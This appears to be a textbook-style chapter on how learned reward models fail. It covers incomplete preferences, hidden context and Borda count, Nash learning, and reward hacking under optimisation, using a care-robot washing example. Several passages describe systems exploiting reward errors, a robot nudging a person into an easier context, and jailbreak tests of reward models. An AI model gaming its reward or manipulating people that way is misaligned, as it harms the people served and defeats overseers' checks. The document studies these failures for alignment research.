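Giving every wash a number assumes that the person can compare any two washes, as the completeness axiom requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people sometimes have a preferential gap, where they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms.

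Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses the small-improvement argument to show that two options can be unequal even when neither seems better. Suppose that neither a career in accounting nor a career in skydiving seems better, and then raise the accountant's salary slightly. If the careers had been exactly equal, the raise would make accounting the better one. But most people who were torn before the raise would still be torn after it, so the careers weren't equal.

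The argument also applies to washing. Suppose a person can have their arm washed in private by the robot, or by a nurse they know and can talk to, and they can't rank the two options. Making the robot's water slightly warmer improves its wash, but may not settle the choice.

Chang concludes that such options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because "better than" may have no sharp boundary, just as "tall" has none. The dispute matters less to engineers than to philosophers, because on any of these accounts the person's answers don't fit a single scale.

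To see how a fitted reward is affected when the person can't rank two options, suppose they choose between such options at random, but choose the warmer robot wash over the original one 88% of the time.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer robot wash chosen over the original | 88% | 75% |
| Warmer robot wash chosen over the nurse | 50% | 63% |
| Nurse chosen over the original robot wash | 50% | 63% |

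The best-fitting rewards are 0.54 for the warmer robot wash, 0 for the nurse and −0.54 for the original robot wash. The person had no preference between the nurse and either robot wash, but these rewards rank the nurse below the warmer wash and above the original. A system trained on these rewards would steer the person away from the nurse once the robot's water was warm.

Letting people say they can't decide helps only a little. In the backflip experiment, Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropped pairs that people couldn't compare. Dropping a pair removes some noise, but the reward model still gives each clip a number.

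Gaps are easy to confuse with other things that philosophers call incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin named "discontinuity": once there is enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any more of the first. For example, once an arm is reasonably clean, any gain in gentleness might matter more than any further gain in cleanliness. A person with that view can still rank every pair of washes. Representing their ranking takes an ordered list or a threshold, as in the earlier discussion of "never", whereas someone with a gap has no ranking to represent.

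### The case for a single score

The arm still has to be washed today, and any wash the robot chooses settles the trade-off in some way. People make such trade-offs all the time, usually without distress, as when they weigh price against quality in a shop or comfort against time on a journey.

A score is also compact. A thousand recorded washes form 499,500 pairs, and a complete list of preferences over those pairs still wouldn't cover a new wash. A reward function can score the new wash immediately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that any practical alternative must also be compact. They suggest rewards with several components, or utilities given as ranges, where two options with overlapping ranges count as a hard choice.

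There is also an old argument that gaps are irrational. Suppose the person in the example holds a ticket for the warmer robot wash. Someone offers to swap it for the nurse, and the person may agree, since they don't prefer either. They may then agree to swap the nurse for the original robot wash. They now have something plainly worse than what they started with, though they disliked neither swap. Johan Gustafsson used arguments of this kind, known as money pumps, to defend completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a reply by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen that the person can avoid the trap by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring the person to rank the nurse against the robot. It seems to me a sound way to avoid the trap, though the person (or the robot) has to remember past offers.

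When someone has no settled preference between the robot and the nurse, the robot should recognise that gap and leave the choice to the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that reliably push people towards one outcome before they have formed a preference.

They accept scalar rewards in narrow contexts without sharp practical or moral dilemmas. In these contexts, they write, people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another, and a single reward can represent the result. Their examples are buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. They add that the system should be bounded, meaning that it does a limited task and then stops, so that a badly learned reward does only local damage. Washing an arm mostly qualifies, since people will trade a little pressure for a shorter wash. Whether a machine should be washing people at all is a different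 kind of question, which comparisons of recorded washes can't answer.

Outside such contexts, a high total can hide a serious failure on one value, just as small gains could outweigh a risk of injury in the discussion of "never". *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this value flattening. The researchers wrote 91 prompts in which values conflict, legitimate parties disagree or essential information is missing, and gave them to four current models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses met the researchers' own criteria for handling the difficulty, for instance by asking whether the user had authorisation, or 27.2% if partial successes are counted. The results, which the researchers present as a demonstration, are consistent with value flattening but don't show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

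### Preferences that change with time and context

A reward fitted in March may be wrong by June, sometimes because the person has learned something, such as that firm washing irritates their skin. In that case, the robot can aim at what the person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution.

When a person's preferences change, sometimes neither the old nor the new ones are better informed, so we can't choose between them on that basis. A person given hurried washes for months may stop minding them. Comparisons collected at that point would favour hurried washes, although the person has only adapted to what was on offer. Using the earlier preferences would ignore how people legitimately change, and averaging over past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set. A system optimised for current preferences can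 also earn more reward by making the person easier to please.

Context raises a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Someone may want a brisk wash before breakfast and a slow one at night, or accept a quick wash because another patient is waiting. Engineers can include the context as an input to the reward function. But if the robot maximises its total reward across contexts, it can gain by influencing which context it is in. Suppose a full wash earns at most 5 and a quick wipe at most 8. The robot can raise its maximum reward by 3 if it talks the person into asking for a wipe, while still following every request. Training the robot on each wash separately removes this incentive, which is one reason to require that the system be bounded.

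### Many people, one ranking

When a reward model is trained on comparisons from many people, its input usually doesn't include who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything like this that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are a person's mood, random errors of judgement, and whether a labeller was instructed to judge helpfulness or safety.

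"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, under hidden context, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose 55% of people rank a brisk wash first, then a gentle one, then a rough one. The other 45% rank gentle first, then rough, then brisk. Everyone answers consistently, and each pair of washes is compared equally often.

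| Wash | Beats brisk | Beats gentle | Beats rough | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Brisk | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Rough | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers brisk to gentle, but the reward ranks gentle first and predicts that it will beat brisk 63% of the time.

The reason lies in what the fit balances. Without a penalty on large rewards, the loss is at its lowest when, for every option $a$,

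$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side adds up the wins that the rewards predict for $a$ against each opponent, and the right side adds up its actual wins, which gives its Borda score. An option with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it must also have a higher Borda score.

If the engineers remove the rough wash from the data, the top two change places. With only brisk and gentle left, brisk wins 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind about either of them.

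The result also depends on how often each pair comes up. Suppose the pairs are drawn at random from the washes the base policy produces, with brisk and gentle equally common. The fitted reward then puts gentle first if more than 10% of those washes are rough, and brisk first if fewer than 10% are. So a reward meant to represent these people depends partly on how clumsy the robot was when the engineers collected the data.

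In this example gentle is arguably the better choice, since it is nobody's last choice and brisk is the last choice of 45%. But Borda count can't reflect how strongly people feel, because each comparison records only which option won. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and 20 to everyone else. The average value is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, so the chatbot should include it. The learned reward will be higher for leaving it out, because that option wins 80% of the comparisons.

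If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the average would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. It is also debatable whether average value is the right target. Using it would protect the low-income students, but it would also give the most influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

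Hidden context does much less harm when it amounts to ordinary noise than when some options divide people. If the random part of people's judgements has the same distribution for every option, and small differences in it are possible, the fitted reward ranks the options by average value.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. In the wash example, the 55% could claim to like rough washes better than gentle ones. Gentle's score would then fall to 0.90 and rough's would rise to 1.00, so brisk would win with 1.10. To do this, they would need to know roughly how the others were answering. A paid contractor has little reason to bother, but users have more reason if they know that their ratings shape a product they rely on.

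### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each option. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and sets the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide spread means that the hidden context makes a large difference to how people value the option. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores.

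The method was tested on a public dataset of chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, labellers chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the more harmless one. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion the labeller used. On the combined data, the mean-and-spread version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% on the helpfulness half and 23% on the harmlessness half. The categorical version's figures, in the same order, were 59%, 37% and 47%. Both versions detected the mixture, but their percentages differ so much that they are more useful for comparing datasets than as measurements.

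Taking the spread of scores into account can also make a system more cautious. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, because it is very helpful and very harmful. A refusal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A system that compares means would choose the detailed answer, but one that compares the scores each answer would exceed 99% of the time would choose the refusal, which gets about 0.8 while the detailed answer gets about −4.0.

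To test this, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Favours the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
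|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, by mean score | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by cautious score | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution alone made things slightly worse, and the improvement came from scoring cautiously. The mean-and-spread version shows the same pattern, with caution reducing the rate from 30.5% to 20.3%. Caution also lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two percentage points relative to the standard model. These figures describe which response the reward model prefers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores, so the reduction in actual jailbreaks could be larger or smaller.

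Caution makes sense here because the disagreement came from a conflict between helpfulness and safety. If people merely have different tastes in washes, the same rule would favour the wash they disagree about least, even if most of them would enjoy another much more.

Other researchers try to uncover the hidden context. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer hidden variables for each user, so different users can have different rewards. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

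Two-way comparisons may contain too little information to reveal groups with opposing preferences. Suppose half of the people rank three washes brisk, gentle, rough, and the other half rank them rough, gentle, brisk. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared, but a ranking of all three from each person would show the two groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons of three options are needed when differences between annotators go unrecorded.

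### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers $A$ to $B$, the rule ranks $A$ higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all the pairs form a consistent ranking, the rule outputs that ranking.

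The wash example violates majority consistency. Majorities prefer brisk to gentle, brisk to rough and gentle to rough, but the fitted reward puts gentle first. Borda count respects unanimity, but this ensures Pareto optimality only if the reward model can give each option any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the options, which restricts the combinations of scores they can produce.

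*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how such restrictions can overturn even one person's clear preference. In a version of its example with washes, the person values cleanliness at 0.5 per unit and gentleness at 1. The reward is also a weighted sum of the two, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

| Wash | Cleanliness | Gentleness | Value to the person | Fitted reward |
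|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers thorough to soft and soft to plain, and always answers accordingly. Thorough differs from the other two mainly in cleanliness, where the difference is large. Increasing the reward's confidence on the two pairs that include thorough lowers the loss more than ranking soft above plain does. The fit therefore puts nearly all its weight on cleanliness and ranks plain above soft. Other weights would reproduce the person's ranking, but they give a higher loss.

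With several people, no explicit limit on the weights is needed. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward is penalized whichever way it points, so disagreement keeps the weights small, much as an explicit limit would. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward computed as a weighted sum can then reverse a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards can fail too. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights, some sets of comparisons from only three voters produce a reversal.

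The voters whose preferences are combined into a reward can also be principles. Some systems have people or models judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If the combined reward violates unanimity, one response can be worse than another on all three and still receive the higher reward.

The proofs rely on hand-built examples in which the reversed pair consists of two nearly identical options, so the practical damage may be small. Hollender and Kraiczy expect the result to extend to deeper networks, including the kind used in language models, but they haven't proved it. They also show that better data can help. When each voter's preferences and the reward are weighted sums and at least two voters differ, the fitted reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all differences have the same size. Equal coverage isn't enough if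 the sizes vary.

Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% want another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% completely.

### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes the majority's choices don't form a ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of people. If the options are washes, one group (31.3% of people) prefers gentle to brisk, another (34.3%) prefers brisk to thorough, and the third (34.3%) prefers thorough to gentle. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs. Across the whole population, gentle therefore beats brisk, brisk beats thorough and thorough beats gentle, each by about two to one.

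No reward can represent this cycle, because each wash would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than the first. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three washes nearly equal rewards, with brisk slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises the reward always chooses brisk. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third of the population, the policy would switch to always choosing gentle.

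Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses as input and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, in which each wins by producing the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. In the wash example, it is to choose brisk and gentle 34.3% of the time each and thorough 31.3% of the time. Small changes in the population change these shares only slightly.

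During training, the current policy and an opponent each produce a response, and the preference model's output is the reward. In one version of the method, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the base policy, and training includes the usual KL penalty. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

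It is less clear how often people's preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have such preferences, but a population can have them even if no individual does. In the analysis of Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, Xing found only a small departure from what a single set of scores can represent.

Even without cycles, a preference model has an advantage because it estimates each pair separately. It would learn that 55% of people prefer brisk to gentle regardless of how many rough washes were in the data. But it still records only which option people choose, not why they choose it or how strongly they prefer it. In this example, the equilibrium in Nash learning is to choose brisk every time, because a majority prefers it to each alternative, so 45% of people always get the wash they like least. The ordinary fitted reward favoured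 gentle, which everyone ranked first or second.

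## Why optimisation makes small errors in a reward matter

A reward can rank nearly all behaviour correctly and still train bad behaviour. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, and a behaviour may score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. As training optimises the reward harder, overrating tends to explain more of the high scores.

### Three answers and a small mistake

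*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot can give three answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability (the probability that it is acceptable) and a spurious score for some feature that people reward in comparisons although it doesn't make an answer acceptable. The learned reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

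| Answer | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the expected acceptability is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The reward looks good because its correlation with acceptability over the base policy's answers is 0.88. Its serious error is that it scores the rare answer 0.02 higher than the good one.

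Suppose training maximises the reward minus the usual KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. The best policy for that objective multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, so $1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation.

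| Strength $1/\beta$ | Good | Middling | Rare | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Acceptability rises to a peak of about 0.86 near a strength of 29, then falls, returning to its starting value by about 121. (Gans gives only the starting value and the limit of 0.4; the values in between follow from the formula.) At first, most of the change comes from replacing middling answers with good ones, whose reward is 0.14 higher. Once the middling answer has almost disappeared, the only remaining difference in reward is the 0.02 that favours the rare answer over the good one, even though the rare answer is less acceptable.

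The expected reward rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. But between an optimisation strength of 30 and the limit, the reward rises by about 0.02 while acceptability falls by 0.46. Experimenters have measured curves of this shape in trained models.

The average size of the error is a poor guide to the effect of optimisation. If the reward gave acceptability a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.6, the good answer would score 0.634 and the rare one 0.628, so stronger optimisation would push acceptability towards 0.9. Gans also proves that if the reward equals the acceptability, no strength of optimisation can lower the expected acceptability. Strong optimisation does damage only when the reward contains an error, and an error near the top of the ranking matters most.

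### Two rewards that never disagree about an improvement

An engineer might hope for a proxy reward that is incomplete but safe, so that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy has a higher expected return than the second under one reward and a lower expected return under the other. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies as equal when the person prefers one, but it never ranks the less preferred policy higher.

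One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for a person who values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no set of clean rooms earns a higher proxy reward than another while being worth less to the person. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the person values those two more. In this example, the proxy can safely omit rooms as long as they are together worth no more than the least valuable room it includes.

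A proxy can also be safe when it ignores differences in value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together higher than the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the person values the kitchen more (3 against 2.5).

These cases are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Under that proxy, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on average, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing. But the person values the first policy at 0.5 and the second at 1.

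Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is simplest when the robot can flip a weighted coin before each wash. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The robot can use the coin to choose between those two policies, and changing the coin's weighting gives every level of return in between.

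Suppose the true reward values a hurried wash as highly as a coin with a 30% chance of the best wash, while the proxy values it as highly as a coin with a 60% chance. Switching from a coin with a 45% chance to the hurried wash would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. To rule this out for every policy, the two percentages must always be equal, and then both rewards rank policies the same way.

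The result also covers policies that choose randomly at each step instead of once at the start. It still holds when we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because either set still allows small changes to a policy in every direction. A neural network's action probabilities can also vary continuously.

For a finite set of policies that don't all visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, useful unhackable proxies always exist. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses some preference. Just before the first reversal, two policies that the true reward ranks differently tie, and no preference has yet been reversed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward and the true one are unhackable over a set of just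 two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. This guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, but it covers the comparison an engineer might care about most.

Unhackability is stricter than safety requires, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem, although training is unlikely to find it. It also counts trivial disagreements between the two rewards and doesn't account for how likely training is to encounter the policies being compared. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements below some size or estimating how often they occur. Meanwhile, they recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before putting it to use. For the care robot, a good score on the learned reward would justify testing how it washes, but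 it would wash people only if the tests went well.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Hackability shows only that a proxy could go wrong, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which it must eventually do so. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so a system that is using all of them can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy reward includes some attributes but omits at least one, and the system keeps improving the proxy as long as it can.

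One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and takes the resources equally from diversity and well-being, the totals change as follows.

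| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system reaches the best possible state halfway along, then keeps going because the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1. This curve has the same shape as the one for the three answers, where the reward favoured an answer for a spurious reason. The losses here come instead from what the proxy leaves out, as everything it includes is correct.

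The first theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could give up a little more of an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise the proxy. The second theorem states that the person ends up below any given level of well-being if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the result impossible or undesirable, for instance because each further gain in an attribute is worth less or uses more resources.

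Both conditions matter. If cleanliness and gentleness were worth the same per unit and the robot could always exchange one for the other at a constant rate, the person would lose nothing when it sacrificed gentleness to get skin cleaner. In practice, a fourth scrub removes little dirt that the third missed, and pressing harder hurts more and more. The roughest possible scrubbing is also much worse than a few missed spots. Whether a robot can scrub that roughly depends on its motors and on whether anyone nearby can stop it. The model covers both with its assumption about how far an attribute can fall.

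Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid this problem. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain for the person, though this is hard to do when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. People can also regularly replace the proxy with one built from the attributes that matter most in the current state. In the example, they would switch to diversity and well-being once those had fallen below revenue and engagement. Replacing the proxy works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and lets them change its goal.

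### Including everything with the wrong weights

A reward fitted to people's overall judgements of washes probably gives some weight to everything they notice. The theorems about omitted attributes don't cover such a reward. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection, made by Neth in 2026, that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what the person values, and that the model leaves out such proxies.

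Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which increase whenever any attribute increases but may trade one attribute off against another at the wrong rate. Suppose a person values gentleness $a$ twice as much as cleanliness $b$, so a wash is worth $2a + b$, while the learned reward is $a + 2b$. If $a^2 + b^2$ can be at most 100, maximising the learned reward gives a cleaner but less gentle wash than the person would choose.

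| Wash | Gentleness | Cleanliness | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the person | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Best for the learned reward | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| All cleanliness | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Reversing the weights loses only a fifth of the value, so Neth's objection matters. A proxy that includes gentleness can tolerate a fairly large error in its weights, but optimising one that omits it selects the last row. The last row also scores highest under some tradeoff proxies. Cross and colleagues prove that every outcome on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, scores highest under some such proxy. How bad the result can be therefore depends on the worst outcome on that frontier. In their example of a restaurant run by an AI system, that could be a great many meals that nobody enjoys.

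A tradeoff proxy does guarantee that full optimisation won't waste anything. A robot trained on one would not be both rough and ineffective if it could be gentler without becoming less effective.

### One wrong entry out of four

In another model, Cross and colleagues give the engineers a much stronger check. The world has a finite number of possible states, the person gives each a value between 0 and 1, and the engineers can limit the share of states that the system values differently from the person. Cross and colleagues call the system's values catastrophic if optimising them without limit drives the expected true value down to the lowest available, for every starting distribution and every method of optimisation that increasingly concentrates on the states the system values most.

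If the person gives no state a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the check allows the proxy to be wrong about even one state. In the proof, the proxy gives the worst state a value of 1 and every other state its correct value, so the worst state scores highest. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

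| Switch settings | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Full optimisation still produces the crash even though three of the four values are right. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so the engineers would have to detect a single wrong value among a million to rule out every such proxy.

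If people consider several states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also lower its values for all of them, because a system might otherwise settle on one. When people use at least three different values, this takes one more mistake than there are perfect states.

The same paper also considers a continuous range of states, where the engineers can require the proxy's values to be close to the true values nearly everywhere. However strict that check is, some catastrophic proxy always passes it too. Such a proxy can follow the true values almost everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst state. Random sampling would almost never land on the spike, but an optimiser would climb it and end up at the worst state.

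These theorems all prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training finds them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely fitting is to produce each possible reward, and they don't. Even if the fitted reward has a harmful peak, policy training might never reach it. The theorems do show that a low error rate on sampled behaviour cannot by itself guarantee safety under unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues take this as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions.

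### Rare outputs with enormous errors

The KL penalty is the usual limit on optimisation. How well it works depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. The dangerous case is a heavy-tailed error, in which very large values are not rare enough for the penalty to protect against them. Kwa and colleagues studied this in 2024, and Cross and colleagues cite their work on when RLHF is likely to go badly wrong.

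Suppose the base policy has a $1/t^2$ chance of producing an output whose reward is too high by more than $t$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million outputs. Consider a policy that copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise produces one of those outputs. Its expected reward is at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.08.

A policy can do better still by using larger errors less often. Errors above a million occur once in $10^{12}$ outputs. Producing one of them in every 10,000 outputs raises the expected reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. As the policy uses even larger errors even less often, the reward grows without limit while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the policy's outputs are the same as before, so people hardly benefit.

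The trick fails if errors become rare quickly as they get larger. With errors that follow a standard normal curve, the one-in-a-million error is only about 4.8. Producing such outputs 1% of the time would add only about 0.05 to the expected reward, for the same KL divergence of 0.08. Raising an output's probability from $p$ to $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon \log(\varepsilon/p)$ to the divergence. For a normal curve, $\log(1/p)$ grows roughly with the square of the error, so the penalty eventually exceeds the gain. For the heavy-tailed curve, it grows only with the logarithm of the error, so the gain always eventually exceeds the penalty.

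Staying close to the base policy limits some kinds of harm, but a small KL divergence doesn't rule out rare, severe harm. A care robot that washes people normally 9,999 times out of 10,000 can't give many people a bad wash, but it could still break someone's arm in the remaining one.

Capping the reward model's output rules out infinite rewards, but it doesn't make optimisation safe. In Gans's example no reward is above 0.64, and acceptability still falls to 0.4 when the penalty is weak. A cap does ensure that some value of $\beta$ will hold the policy near its starting point, but choosing the value that gives the best behaviour requires some measure of the true reward.

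### How much a correlation guarantees

People choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) therefore requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

A correlation gives a guarantee that weakens as the policy moves away. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation, assumed positive. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has a variance of $1 - \rho^2$. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits how much a new policy can gain from that part, which gives

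$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. If $r$ is the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability, the divergence is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the base policy's outputs. For Gans's three answers, with $\rho = 0.88$, the inequality gives a lower bound on the expected acceptability at each strength.

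| Strength $1/\beta$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed acceptability | Actual acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 23 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 3.9 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The guarantee is close to the actual result in this example. It ensures an improvement over the base policy's 0.743 at a strength of 100 but not at 200.

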